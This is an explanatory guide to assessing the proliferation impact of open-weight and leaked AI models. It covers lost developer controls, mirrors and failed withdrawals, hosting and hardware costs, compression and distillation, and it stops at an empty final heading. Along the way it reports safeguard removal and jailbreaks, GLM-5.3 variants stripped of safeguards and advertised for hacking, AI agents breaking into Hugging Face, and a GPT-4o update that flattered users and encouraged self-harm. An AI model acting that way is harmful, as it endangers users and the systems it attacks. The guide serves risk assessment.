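# How to Assess the Proliferation Impact of Open-Weight and Leaked AI Models

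## What changes when a model's weights leave the developer's control

An AI model's weights are the numbers its developer sets during training that determine how the model turns a question into an answer. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude, has billions of them, stored in a set of computer files. Anyone who has the files can run the model, change it and pass it on. Some developers publish the files for anyone to download, which makes the model *open-weight*. Others keep the files and sell access to a *closed* model through a service they control, though the files occasionally leak. The *proliferation impact* of a release or leak is what it lets outsiders do that they could not otherwise have done, or not as soon or as cheaply.

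Copying a model costs almost nothing compared with making one. Training the most powerful models takes vast computing infrastructure, specialist staff and billions of dollars (ProtoThema, *No one is safe*, 2026). Someone who obtains the weights gets much of the result without paying for it, and can also run the model without its *safeguards*, the refusal training, filters, monitoring and account bans that developers use to try to prevent misuse.

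### What else a user needs

To run a model, a user needs its weights and inference software, which loads the weights and computes the model's answers. Good inference software is available for free. The weights have to sit in fast memory while the model runs, so a small model will run on a laptop, but the largest ones need servers full of specialised chips. The user also needs some skill, and how much depends on the task. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) sorts users into four tiers. Ordinary users run the model with existing software and bypass tools that other people have published. Skilled developers can retrain a model a little, using public tools and a single machine. Professional teams can retrain it fully and build larger systems around it. The top tier consists of organisations with money, data and computers comparable to the developer's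 own.

People who have a model's weights can use and modify it without the training data or code, which most developers who publish weights keep private. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) prefer the term "open-weight" to the looser "open-source" because downloaders can modify the model extensively but can't rebuild it from scratch. Published weights usually come with a licence, and some licences forbid particular uses, but in practice users can ignore these terms where no one can enforce them. Özcan and colleagues cite the allegation that Chinese military users adapted Meta's models although the licence prohibited military use.

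A closed model runs on the developer's computers, so users send requests and receive answers without ever having the weights. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, compared a model to a helper. Some companies control your dealings with the helper, while others hand over one that "you just get to take home and do whatever you want with". *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes a spectrum of access, from models that a company reserves for its own staff, through various kinds of hosted access, to full releases of weights, data and code. For proliferation, the most important step is the download of the weights, because until then the developer can still reverse its decision.

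### The controls a developer loses

The developer of a closed model handles every request to it, so the developer can monitor use, ban accounts, apply filters, update the model and withdraw it. It can do these things only while the model runs on computers it controls.

Developers rely on monitoring to detect misuse. In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed that people had used its model Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development". CBS News pointed out that the company could detect this partly because Claude runs on a system it oversees. When the same kind of user runs an open-weight model at home, no one else receives a record of it.

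Monitoring lets a developer ban users, as Anthropic did when it closed the accounts involved and reported them. A developer can also restrict an account without banning it. OpenAI wrote in September 2026 that its GPT-6 Astra model refuses a broader range of risky hacking requests from accounts that the company assesses as higher risk. A downloaded copy has no accounts, so the developer cannot ban anyone or treat one user more strictly than another.

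Filters are separate programs that scan requests and answers and block the dangerous ones. A developer can publish filters alongside the weights, and honest businesses may well want them, but Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that anyone who runs the model can trivially disable them. Refusal training changes the weights themselves, so every copy of the model includes it, but it can still be bypassed. After testing the open-weight model GLM-5.2 in July 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) noted that users who host an open-weight model themselves can get round its safeguards, however well those safeguards hold up against cleverly worded requests.

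A developer that controls its model's weights can repair a safeguard for every user at once. OpenAI, for example, retests its models against the jailbreaks (requests worded to get past a model's refusals) that it found in earlier rounds, and a fix takes effect as soon as the company installs it. Tse and colleagues observe that with open weights, a fix works only if people choose to adopt it. A careful company will, but someone who downloaded the model to misuse it has good reason to keep the old version.

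Withdrawal is the bluntest of the five. When testers found in April 2025 that an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o flattered users to excess and encouraged self-harm, the company restored the previous version. Casper and colleagues compare this with gpt-oss-120b, another OpenAI model, which has open weights and more than three million downloads a month. OpenAI could not have withdrawn it in the same way. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US government directive to cut off all foreign nationals from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), dated the same day, announced that the company would disable both models for all customers. If the weights had been public, a directive to the company would have shut down its own service but not the copies other people already had.

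In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute describes a developer's options for controlling a model as "lost permanently" once its weights are released. This loss is easy to overstate, because controls on closed models are imperfect too. Some developers let customers retrain a closed model through a paid service, and Tse and colleagues note that such retraining can override its safety guardrails. Release therefore takes the developer from imperfect control to almost none. How much that matters depends on how well the controls were working, which an assessor has to find out case by case.

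### Publication, public leak and theft

Weights leave a developer's control in three ways, and the same file can have very different effects depending on which it was.

When a developer plans to publish a model's weights, it chooses the date and how much testing to do first. In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai said that its new model GLM-5.3 was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Tse and colleagues, in a framework co-written with Z.ai, present this as a model of staged release, in which vetted security partners got access first, then users of Z.ai's own service, and the weights were published last. Staging gives time to prepare but doesn't guarantee that the released model will be safe.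 *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) tested the model and concluded that Z.ai had released it without meaningful safeguards. The researchers work at Anthropic, a competitor, so their finding is worth checking against other testers' results, but that is not a good reason to ignore it.

A leak occurs when weights leave the developer's control without its consent. In a public leak, someone posts the files where anyone can download them. Copies then spread much as they do after a planned release, but the developer has had no chance to choose the timing, finish its tests or warn the people who will have to defend against the model. The developer may even have decided to withhold the model because of what it can do.

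When a model's weights are stolen, there may be only one copy outside the company, but the thief may be well equipped to use it. Security assessments reported in December 2026 rated OpenAI and Anthropic at or slightly below level three on a five-level scale from the research organisation RAND. According to ProtoThema, this suggests that they can withstand conventional attacks but remain vulnerable to espionage by technically advanced states. A state can run the largest models and has the staff to retrain them. It also has good reasons to keep the theft secret, so the developer may not know that anything is missing. A thief who initially keeps the weights private can still sell or post them later, turning the theft into a public leak.

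### A difference between two worlds

Proliferation impact is the difference between what people can do if a model's weights get out and what they could do if the weights stayed where they were, given the same history up to that point. Nobody can observe both outcomes, so an assessor must always estimate at least one of them.

A hypothetical example shows why the subtraction matters. Suppose that without the model, 1,000 people a year attempt a certain kind of fraud and 2% succeed, for a total of 20 successes. With the model, the success rate rises to 3% and another 200 people try because the fraud looks easier, for a total of 36. The model's impact is 16 additional successes a year. An investigator who found the model in use in all 36 cases might report an impact of 36, though 20 frauds would have happened anyway. An analyst who looked only at the success rate among the original 1,000 people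 would report 10 and miss the 6 successes among the newcomers.

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) set out the standard framework for assessing *marginal risk*, the risk that open models add beyond closed models and older technology such as web search, in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They ask an analyst to identify the threat and who is behind it, establish how much of that harm already happens and what defences exist, and only then look for evidence that open models make it worse. The analyst must also consider how easily new defences could address the added risk, and state the assumptions behind the estimate. They applied this framework to seven earlier studies of misuse, on subjects from bioweapons to voice-cloning scams, and found the analysis incomplete in six, though they noted that an incomplete analysis isn't necessarily wrong. A typical gap was in biology,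 where open language models could produce accurate information about dangerous pathogens, but so could a web search. A study that tested only the model couldn't show how much risk the model had added.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also measures risk against a world without the release, but warns that small increases can add up to a large one. If each new model is compared only with the one before it, every release can look harmless while the total risk rises. This is a reason to choose the comparison carefully, but it doesn't justify treating everything a model can do as newly possible.

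Proliferation impact also includes abilities that most people would welcome. According to AISI, an organisation can run an open-weight model privately, adapt it to its own work, and rely on it without fear that a provider will alter or retire it. Open weights also help defenders. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, Hugging Face used open-weight models to investigate because the guardrails on leading closed models had misclassified the work as an attack and blocked it, CBS News reported. More than 70 companies argued in a July 2026 letter that openness broadens defensive capability in this way. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, responded to a related claim that open weights make safeguards easier to develop, saying the opposite seemed to him at least as likely. An impact estimate can inform that dispute, but it doesn't settle whether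 a release was worth it.

### What an assessor has to estimate

The difference between the two worlds breaks down into six quantities.

1. *Who has copies.* After a publication or a public leak this soon means anyone who wants one. After a theft it may mean one organisation, and the assessor may have to guess which.
2. *Who can run them.* Having a file is no use to a person without the computers or the skill to load it.
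3. *What the model can do at worst.* This is its *worst-case capability*: the most that a determined and skilled user could get from it after removing the safeguards and training it further. How the model behaves on the day of release is a poor guide.
4. *What was available before.* The *baseline* is everything the same people could already use, such as web search, closed models and earlier open-weight models.
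5. *How much people gain.* *Uplift* is the improvement in a person's chance, speed or quality at a task when he or she has the model, compared with the baseline. A model can score very well on a test and give little uplift to an expert who already knows the answers.
6. *How long the difference lasts.* Copies do not expire. The difference can still shrink, because an equally capable model might have come out a few months later anyway, or because defenders fix the flaws that the model is good at finding.

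The impact is smaller when people could already do more without the model, and it grows with each of the other five quantities. The six are not independent. Tse and colleagues stress that ordinary users don't have to do the difficult work themselves, because a professional team can strip a model's safeguards once and post the result for everyone else. Worst-case capability therefore matters even when few people could reach it unaided, since only one of them has to share the modified model.

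On hacking tests, AISI's measurements and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put the best open-weight models of 2026 roughly four to seven months behind closed models. Closed models have become dangerous in this field. OpenAI rates a model "Critical" if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems and build working attacks on them without human help. In August 2026 OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out that level for Astra, and it has since given the model that rating. Irregular's outside evaluation, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, found that offensive use could pose meaningful risk to real systems, though the model did not succeed against fully hardened targets. Anthropic had earlier limited its own strongest hacking model, Claude Mythos Preview, to trusted defenders, who used the head start to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities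 in critical software. Fasano and colleagues reported that within five months GLM-5.3, which anyone could download, had strong abilities of the same kind. If the gap stays the same, a model with Astra's abilities will be free to download in the first half of 2027.

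## How copies spread and why withdrawing a model does not undo its release

Any list of who has copies of a published model goes out of date within hours. The Chinese company Moonshot AI published the 2.8 trillion weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026, and another user posted a complete copy on Hugging Face the same day. The copy has 118 files totalling 1.56 terabytes. Transferring it takes about 3.5 hours at 1 gigabit per second, nearly a day and a half on a 100-megabit home line, and about 21 minutes on a 10-gigabit data-centre link.

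Kimi K3 is unusually large. ComfyUI Wiki's *Mage-Flow* (2026) describes an image generator released by Microsoft that has 4 billion weights. At two bytes per weight, it takes up 8 gigabytes and downloads over the 1-gigabit connection in about a minute. File size therefore does little to limit who can hold a copy of a model, though it greatly affects who can run one.

### Where the copies go

Moonshot's model card, the description that accompanies the weights, links to a second host, the Chinese platform ModelScope, so the model was available from two hosts from the start. Other users then upload copies, called mirrors, to their own accounts, and a mirror can have a different name from the original. Hugging Face's *Duplicate from moonshotai/Kimi-K2-Instruct-0905* records a full copy of an earlier Moonshot model under an unrelated name, which a search for "Kimi" would miss.

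Peer-to-peer networks don't need a central host. Pirate Face's *Turn AI into torrents that live forever* offers open models as magnet links. Each link contains a *hash*, a short code computed from a file's contents. The user's software collects pieces of the file from whoever on the network has them, then uses the hash to check that they are genuine. No single company can switch the network off, but a link works only while people who hold the pieces stay online, so Pirate Face exaggerates when it advertises links that "can never be taken down".

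Many copies are on private disks where nobody else can see them. Software that loads a model from Hugging Face usually saves the files on the user's machine, so people end up with a copy without deciding to keep one.

Hosting companies download the weights once and sell access to thousands of customers who never download the files themselves. Featherless' *Kimi K3* (2026) is the sales page for one such service, while Dell's *Kimi K3* offers the model to organisations that would rather run it on their own Dell server.

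Each of these holders can also make derivative models by retraining the weights, compressing them or merging them with another model's. A hash can identify exact copies, but changing a single weight changes the hash. Researchers have also tried watermarking the weights, but Casper and colleagues report that current watermarks can become undetectable after ordinary changes such as compression, retraining or merging. Other methods infer a model's parentage by comparing its weights with those of possible ancestors. Existing versions don't handle merged models, and charting all of Hugging Face this way would take millions of comparisons, so assessors can sample a model's descendants but can't yet trace them all.

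### What a download count measures

The download count on a model's page is the most convenient evidence of spread. Hugging Face displays a count for the last month that covers only that page. It counts requests for files, so an automated system that fetches the model every morning can add 30 downloads a month even though no one new has obtained a copy.

People can also fake download counts. *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes a malicious page that imitated a small OpenAI model. Within 18 hours, the page showed about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes, enough to top Hugging Face's trending list. Investigators suspect that the attackers inflated both numbers to make the page look trustworthy.

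Download counts also miss some copies. Hugging Face does not track downloads for some pages, including a Mage-Flow mirror discussed below, and it can't count files shared over peer-to-peer networks or copied from one disk to another. If a hosting company serves 100,000 customers from one copy, the count may rise by only one. The number of people with access can therefore be higher or lower than the download count. The count is still useful for comparing interest in similar models on the same site, or for spotting a sudden rise.

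### The chance that every copy disappears

Suppose 1,000 people hold a model, the developer asks them all to delete it, and each does so independently with probability 0.99. On average, ten holders keep their copies, and the chance that no copy survives is 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000. If each holder complies with probability 0.999 instead, the chance of complete deletion rises to only 37%. With a compliance probability of 0.99, the chance of complete deletion is about 50% even if there are only 69 holders.

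Real holders' decisions are correlated, which can help the developer. If all 1,000 copies sat on one company's servers, that company could delete them together, and the chance of complete deletion would return to 0.99. But holders also differ in how likely they are to delete, which lowers the chance. If 990 of them were certain to delete and 10 were certain to refuse, the average probability would still be 0.99, but the chance of complete deletion would be zero. When holders decide independently, the chance of complete deletion for a given average is highest if they are all equally likely to delete, so 0.00004 is the best case for an average of 0.99. The people who rush to download a model that may soon vanish probably include some who want to preserve it.

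The calculation also assumes that nobody makes a new copy while the others are deleting theirs. One person who keeps the file can replace all the copies that the other 999 deleted. But someone who leaves it on an unplugged disk adds nothing to what anyone else can do. Whether a withdrawal fails in practice depends on whether the people who kept copies post the model again and, if so, where and how soon.

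### What happened when people tried

In April 2024 a Microsoft research team released the language model WizardLM-2 and deleted it from GitHub and Hugging Face within hours. In a post of 16 April that Android Authority reproduced, the team apologised for having "accidentally missed" a required toxicity test. By then several people had downloaded the weights and re-uploaded them to both sites, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*.

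The hosting company OctoAI had already begun to serve WizardLM-2 under a generic name, and it kept doing so after the withdrawal. It also had a testing firm run toxicity tests. OctoAI's *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B* reports that the model scored 98.33, against 89.46 for the model Microsoft had retrained to make it, with higher scores meaning less toxic output. OctoAI had a commercial interest in that result, and the tests covered insults and threats, not dangerous skills. OctoAI also described a surge of interest from Reddit users who presumed the model was toxic. The withdrawal may well have won WizardLM-2 more users than a quiet release would have.

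The image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 had been public for about two years when the company Runway removed it from Hugging Face on 29 August 2024. Stanford researchers had identified it as the most popular model for generating explicit imagery, and one of them wanted distributors to withdraw models that could still produce images of child abuse. Runway described the removal as a "planned deprecation" of models it no longer maintained, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*.

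The removal first broke other people's software, because some tools looked up Runway's page each time they loaded a related model. On 30 August, dn6 explained on Hugging Face that anyone with a saved copy could carry on as before and that everyone else could point the software to another version. A community mirror was in place by 7 September, nine days after the removal, and its Hugging Face page later showed 2.36 million downloads. The hosting company DeepInfra still offers the model (*Stable Diffusion v1.5*).

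Comfy-Org's *Stable Diffusion v1.5* archive contains two versions of the model file. One has the same hash as Runway's original. The other stores the same model in a more compact number format, so its hash is different. A platform that blocked uploads matching the original's hash would catch only the first.

Civitai, a site for sharing image models, faced a much larger clean-up in May 2025, when it banned models that recreate real people's likenesses. Users had made many of these models for non-consensual pornography. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* attributes the ban to new laws and pressure from payment processors. Civitai gave uploaders a short notice period, which users spent organising an archive on the chat service Discord. Some shared software that moved models to Hugging Face in batches.

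Researchers at the University of Zurich found that Civitai had deleted at least 50,000 such models. By July, a reporter working from their list had found more than 5,000 of them on Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. The uploaders had given them names such as "Test model", and a separate website let people find them by their old name, old address or hash. The reporter's count was a minimum, so the other 45,000 may have been gone or may just not have been found. The ban may have put a large share of them out of easy reach, which neither of the 2024 withdrawals did.

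The 2026 cases look much the same. Microsoft released Mage-Flow on 22 July under the MIT licence, which lets anyone redistribute the files, and later removed the model from Hugging Face. In *Mage-Flow*, M-vdBerg offers a copy described as byte-identical and downloaded around 30 July, but does not explain why Microsoft removed the original. The line that should identify Microsoft's exact version still contains a placeholder, so a cautious user would want independent confirmation that the copy matches the original.

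In early October 2026 Hugging Face took down a version of GLM-5.3 whose uploader had removed its safeguards and advertised it for offensive hacking. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, found in November that the same uploader still offered another GLM-5.3 with its safeguards removed, on a page that asked users to accept conditions first. A version therefore remained available without anyone having to re-upload it. Hugging Face did not answer questions about why it had removed one and left the others.

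These cases probably overstate how well models survive withdrawal, because obscure models that disappear for good rarely get written about. But a model capable enough to worry an assessor is unlikely to be obscure.

### What can still be changed

The developer, the platforms and the companies that sell access can still influence how easily people get the model and what they get next. How much their influence matters depends on the user. In the table, a casual user is someone who will follow a link or use a tool that someone else has set up but will give up after about an hour, while a determined user will spend days and some money. The entries are judgements based on the cases above, not measurements.

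| What changes | Casual users | Determined users |
|---|---|---|
| Official hosting ends | An obstacle for days, until a mirror becomes well known | Almost no effect |
| Licence tightens | Little effect | Little effect, unless the user is a company with something to lose |
| Platforms hide the model from search | A substantial obstacle | A short delay |
| Developer stops publishing updates | Keep the present model, miss the next one | The same |
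| Companies stop selling access | A large obstacle if the model is too big for a home computer | Higher costs |

Once official hosting ends, finding a copy of a model can take as little as asking on a forum. After the Stable Diffusion removal, the Hugging Face user aki0327 asked for access to the missing page in the thread *runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 returns 404*, and a reply named a repository with the same content.

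Withdrawal makes downloading riskier because users can no longer compare a copy with the official file. The fake OpenAI page copied the real description almost word for word and installed software that stole passwords and cryptocurrency from Windows computers. Investigators found six more pages with a similar loader, several under names resembling popular models. In Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*, Microsoft and NVIDIA advise companies to check a model file's cryptographic signature before trusting it, and to record a missing signature as an open risk. A careful business may well avoid an unsigned mirror, but criminals can take the same precautions, and some will accept the risk.

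A licence mostly constrains people who can be sued. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 License* (2026) opens by granting permission, free of charge, to anyone who obtains a copy. If Moonshot later released a new version under stricter terms, people who already had the old one could generally rely on the terms they received it under. The MIT licence on Mage-Flow makes M-vdBerg's mirror legal, although M-vdBerg offers to remove it if a rights holder asks.

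Search visibility matters because most people find models by typing a name into a search box. The generic names on the Civitai archive would have prevented people from finding its models this way, but its organisers then built a better index. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* later reported that the material was not difficult to find. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could strip a model's safeguards themselves, but that offering everyone a model without safeguards is a different matter. By that reasoning, a takedown can be worthwhile even when it has no effect on the most dangerous users.

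The developer has full control only over what it has not yet published. If Moonshot kept the successor to Kimi K3 closed, users could not download it, and even a skilled team would have to improve the old version itself. But the old version would remain in circulation. Comfy-Org describes Stable Diffusion 1.5 as several major generations out of date, yet people were still downloading it in large numbers. Microsoft and NVIDIA warn that retrained weights may arrive too late to meet a new threat, so they recommend that companies protect their own services with filters and access limits, which are quicker to update.

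Commercial supply is the most promising of the five for very large models. Hosting companies have addresses, bank accounts and reputations, and payment processors pushed Civitai into deleting tens of thousands of models. But hosts don't automatically follow the developer's lead, as OctoAI and DeepInfra showed, so someone has to press them. A determined user can still rent general-purpose servers and load a private copy.

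### The last reversible stage

Many developers offer a model as a service before they publish its weights. During that time outsiders can use the model but can't copy it, so the developer can still repair it, restrict it or cancel the release. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published the weights 11 days later, on 27 July. In between, a British government test put the model's hacking abilities well behind those of the leading closed models, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*.

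Such windows do not appear to have been standard practice. Casper and colleagues reviewed the documentation of 16 prominent open-weight models, mostly from 2025, and found no mention of staged release for safety. They caution that developers may have taken steps they did not report.

While a developer still runs the only service, outside testers can measure what the model does, security researchers can find requests that get past its refusals, and the developer can see what ordinary users ask for. Suppose one conversation in 100,000 seeks serious help with a crime, and the developer's monitors catch every such conversation. The developer then has a 95% chance of seeing at least one in 300,000 conversations. If it sees none, the true rate is probably lower than one in 100,000.

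That inference can fail because people who want to hide what they do may know that the weights are coming, wait 11 days, and then run the model where nobody keeps a log. A low count of misuse during the window is therefore weak evidence about misuse afterwards, though a high count is still strong evidence of trouble.

A developer also learns little from ordinary use of the service about what happens once people retrain the model. It can learn some of this by letting customers retrain the model on its servers. Casper and colleagues suggest that a developer who plans to publish the model anyway would typically not want to restrict the training data, because it wants to see realistic misuse. Malicious customers would then have little reason to disguise what they were doing. This seems right for customers whose only worry is being refused, but less so for those who fear that the developer will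 report them.

Casper and colleagues also discuss ways to give people part of a model, or a locked one, before full release:

- In a *split deployment*, users run most of the model themselves while the developer keeps some of its layers on a server. Attackers can easily reconstruct small hidden portions of small models. Researchers don't yet know how the cost of doing so grows with the size of the model and the share that stays hidden.
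- *Hardware locking* ties a model to particular secure machines, which smaller users may not be able to afford.
- *Homomorphic encryption* makes it possible to compute with data that stays encrypted, so a developer could publish a scrambled model and keep control of who can use it. Existing systems handle models with tens of millions of weights, and Kimi K3 has about 100,000 times as many.

A release cannot be fully undone even if no weights get out while the model is available. Users can save the model's answers and train another model on them, a technique known as distillation, and cancelling the release won't retrieve those answers. But the answers are a poorer substitute for the original model than its weights.

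A delay before release also does little good if the developer would release the model regardless of what it learned. GLM-5.3 still lacked meaningful safeguards after its two-week delay, according to Fasano and colleagues. When a developer announces a delay, an assessor should ask which test result would have made it cancel the release.

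## Who can run the model, and at what cost

Someone who downloads Kimi K3 to a home computer has the same file as Moonshot, but the computer has far too little fast memory to run it usefully. Servers get that memory from *accelerators*, chips that multiply large sets of numbers at high speed. People who don't own enough accelerators can still use the model in other ways, but they have to spend money, give up some privacy or accept reduced capability.

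### The memory a model needs

The basic sum is:

memory in bytes = number of weights × bits per weight ÷ 8

Moonshot trained most of Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights to work at 4 bits each. At that precision, the weights take up 2.8 trillion × 4 ÷ 8 bytes, or 1.4 terabytes. The Nvidia H200, a common data-centre accelerator, has 141 gigabytes of memory, so holding the weights alone takes at least ten H200s.

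In practice, ten H200s are not enough. Runpod, a company that rents out accelerators, explains that parts of the model use 16 bits per weight, which raises the average to about 4.5 bits and accounts for the 1.56 TB download. Storing the weights alone takes twelve H200s. The model also needs working memory for the text it is reading and writing, and accelerators usually come eight to a server. The Hugging Face user local0state ran Kimi K3 on two servers with sixteen H200s in total. Each chip held about 103 GB of weights and had 8 GB reserved for working memory.

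Newer chips have more memory, but eight of Nvidia's B200s, with 1,536 GB between them, still fall about 25 GB short. Eight B300s have 2,304 GB, enough for Runpod to run Kimi K3 on one server, but only with text up to about an eighth of the longest the model can handle. The developers of vLLM, a free program for running AI models, give a server of that class as the minimum and recommend several for real traffic.

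Most of the weights in this memory are idle at any moment. Kimi K3 is a *mixture-of-experts* model, which means its weights are divided into groups called experts. It uses only 16 of its 896 experts for each *token*, the word or piece of a word that a model reads or writes in one step. About 104 billion weights are active at a time, but the rest must stay accessible because the next token may need different experts. Home users can keep the idle experts in ordinary computer memory, which is cheaper but slower.

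Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B, released in April 2026, has 27 billion weights, which take up 13.5 GB at 4 bits each. The Nvidia RTX 5090, a gaming card that the research group Epoch AI priced at under $2,500, has 32 GB of memory, so the whole model fits with plenty of memory left for running it. According to the blog Neoteric (2026), Qwen3.6-27B solved 77.2% of the problems on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, against 87.6% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, released six days earlier. A model with a hundredth of Kimi K3's weights can therefore come fairly close to a leading closed model on some tests, so the size of the largest open model is a poor guide to what people can do at home.

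### Renting a server

Anyone with a credit card can rent eight B300s, though few people can afford to buy them. Runpod lists them at $71.92 an hour and estimates that setting up Kimi K3 takes an hour, most of it spent moving the weights. At that price, a five-hour session costs about $360, a weekend about $3,450, and a year of continuous use about $630,000. Prices vary between suppliers and have been rising. The cloud company Nebius raised its rate for a B300 from $7.85 to $9.50 an hour on 1 October 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*. At the new rate, eight would cost $76 an hour.

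Someone who rents a server to run the model can use all of its abilities, retrain it, and do nearly everything else an owner of the hardware could. For misuse, the main difference is that the rental company knows who paid and for how long, though it doesn't normally see what the customer asks the model.

Setting up the server takes skill, at least at first. local0state tried vLLM, which loaded 130 GB of weights onto each chip instead of the expected 98 GB and left too little working memory. Doubling the number of chips barely helped. A different program worked after two repairs, one of which stopped sixteen processes from interfering with each other's temporary files. local0state then posted the settings and scripts for others to copy. Runpod's guide does much the same for its customers, so the skill needed to run a new model falls quickly after release, even if the hardware requirements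 don't.

### Letting a host run it

Users who don't want to manage a server can go to a hosting company. Within days of announcing Kimi K3, Moonshot had so much demand that it stopped taking new subscribers. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* quotes Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who argues that publishing the weights lets a company "unlock all that extra compute capacity" that others have built. Once one host offers the model, ordinary users no longer face a hardware barrier.

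For light use, a hosted service is also far cheaper than a private server. Sixteen H200s cost $86.40 an hour to rent at Nebius's October price of $5.40 each. At the 16.8 tokens a second that local0state measured for a single request, a 2,000-token answer takes about two minutes and costs about $2.85. Runpod offers a hosted Kimi K3 at what it describes as cents per prompt. A private server is worth the cost only if it is in use most of the time.

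Users of a hosted model give up privacy and control. The host can log requests, filter them and ban customers, which restores some of the controls that the developer lost. But these controls vary between hosts. A customer banned by one host can try another, and a host could choose to serve a version without safeguards to anyone who pays. That would give people with no hardware and little skill access to something close to the model's worst-case capability. An assessor should therefore find out which companies host a model, what they check about their customers, and whether any of them serves a version without safeguards.

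### What a run costs

Britain's AISI also measured what it costs to use models for hacking. It gave each model up to 100 million tokens to attack a *cyber range*, a simulated company network with deliberate weaknesses. AISI estimated that a run cost about $85 with Anthropic's closed models Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro.

These figures use each model developer's advertised prices. AISI ran the open-weight models through other providers, so it warns that real costs may vary. A list price can also include a discount that the developer later withdraws, and it doesn't apply to someone who rents a server by the hour. The comparison is better evidence of what a customer would pay than of what the computing costs.

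DeepSeek V4-Pro's run was the cheapest, but it got less far through the network than Opus 4.5. To account for such differences, AISI compared costs on shorter tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, about 2.5 times as much as the open-weight GLM-5.2 ($6.12). Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, about 45 times as much as the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro ($0.28).

Low prices also allow more attempts. For the $85 that one Opus run costs, an attacker could pay for 71 runs of DeepSeek V4-Pro. Repeated runs will eventually succeed if the model fails partly by chance, but if it lacks a necessary skill, all 71 will probably fail at the same point.

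### Shrinking the model

*Quantisation* stores each weight with fewer bits, which saves memory but makes the model less precise. The memory formula gives the size of the saving. Kimi K3 already uses about 4.5 bits per weight, so further cuts degrade it substantially. Unsloth, a company that publishes compressed models, measured this by checking how often each compressed version would pick the same next token as the full model. The smallest version in the table comes from another uploader, whose own scores appear in Hugging Face's *Kimi K3 GGUF*.

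| Version of Kimi K3 | Size | Bits per weight | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 1,561 GB | 4.5 | None |
| Unsloth, larger | 861 GB | 2.5 | Picks the same token 90.4% of the time |
| Unsloth, smaller | 594 GB | 1.7 | Picks the same token 78.9% of the time |
| Another uploader | 330 GB | 0.9 | General knowledge test: 79.5%, down from 85%; competition mathematics: 92.5%, down from 96%; short programming tasks: unchanged at 94.5% |

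The scores for the 330 GB version are surprisingly good, but they come from short tests, and small losses add up over long tasks. A model that gets each step of a 100-step job right 99% of the time completes the whole job 37% of the time. At 98% a step, that falls to 13%. An assessor therefore has to test a compressed model on a long attack to know whether it can still carry one out.

Versions of a model that are similar in size can differ greatly in quality. Unsloth compared its own 594 GB version with someone else's 619 GB version using perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options a model has for the next token. The full model scored 1.46, Unsloth's version 2.58 and the other version 54.56. Unsloth has an interest in making its rivals look worse, but a gap this large suggests that how a version is made matters a great deal.

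Another way to shrink a model is to remove parts of it. To fit Kimi K3 on a single Mac Studio desktop with 512 GB of memory, hellohazime, in *Kimi-K3-REAP640-IQ1_S-GGUF*, deleted 256 of the 896 experts, those that English text and programming hardly use. The resulting model is 441 GB and is presumably worse than the original at other tasks.

Speed is the remaining obstacle for home users. The 330 GB version produces about 12.5 tokens a second on three of Nvidia's DGX Spark desktop computers. Unsloth's *Kimi K2* describes an earlier Moonshot model, with 1 trillion weights, running at about 5 tokens a second on one 24 GB card and 256 GB of ordinary memory. Either speed is tolerable for a single question. But if an AISI-style hacking run required the model to write only 1 million of its 100 million tokens, the writing would take 22 hours at the faster speed and more than two days at the slower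 one, before counting the time to read the other 99 million.

### Training a smaller model on the large one's answers

A developer can distil a large model into a small one instead of compressing it to fit small hardware. In Epoch AI's data, Qwen2.5 32B, which fits on one gaming card when compressed, answered 47% of the questions in GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science problems. After DeepSeek trained it on the output of its own, much larger R1 model, the score rose to 62%. The new version takes no more memory than the original.

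A small model may learn to imitate a large one on the kinds of question in its training set and still be weaker elsewhere. *Intelligence per Watt* (2025) compared small models with leading ones on everyday chat and reasoning questions, and the small models did as well or better on 23.2% of them in 2023 and 71.3% in 2025. Each question needed only one reply, so the comparison doesn't cover long tasks in which a model has to plan, use tools and recover from its own mistakes. The results are more relevant to someone who wants advice than to someone who wants a model to hack systems on its own.

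### How access spreads after release

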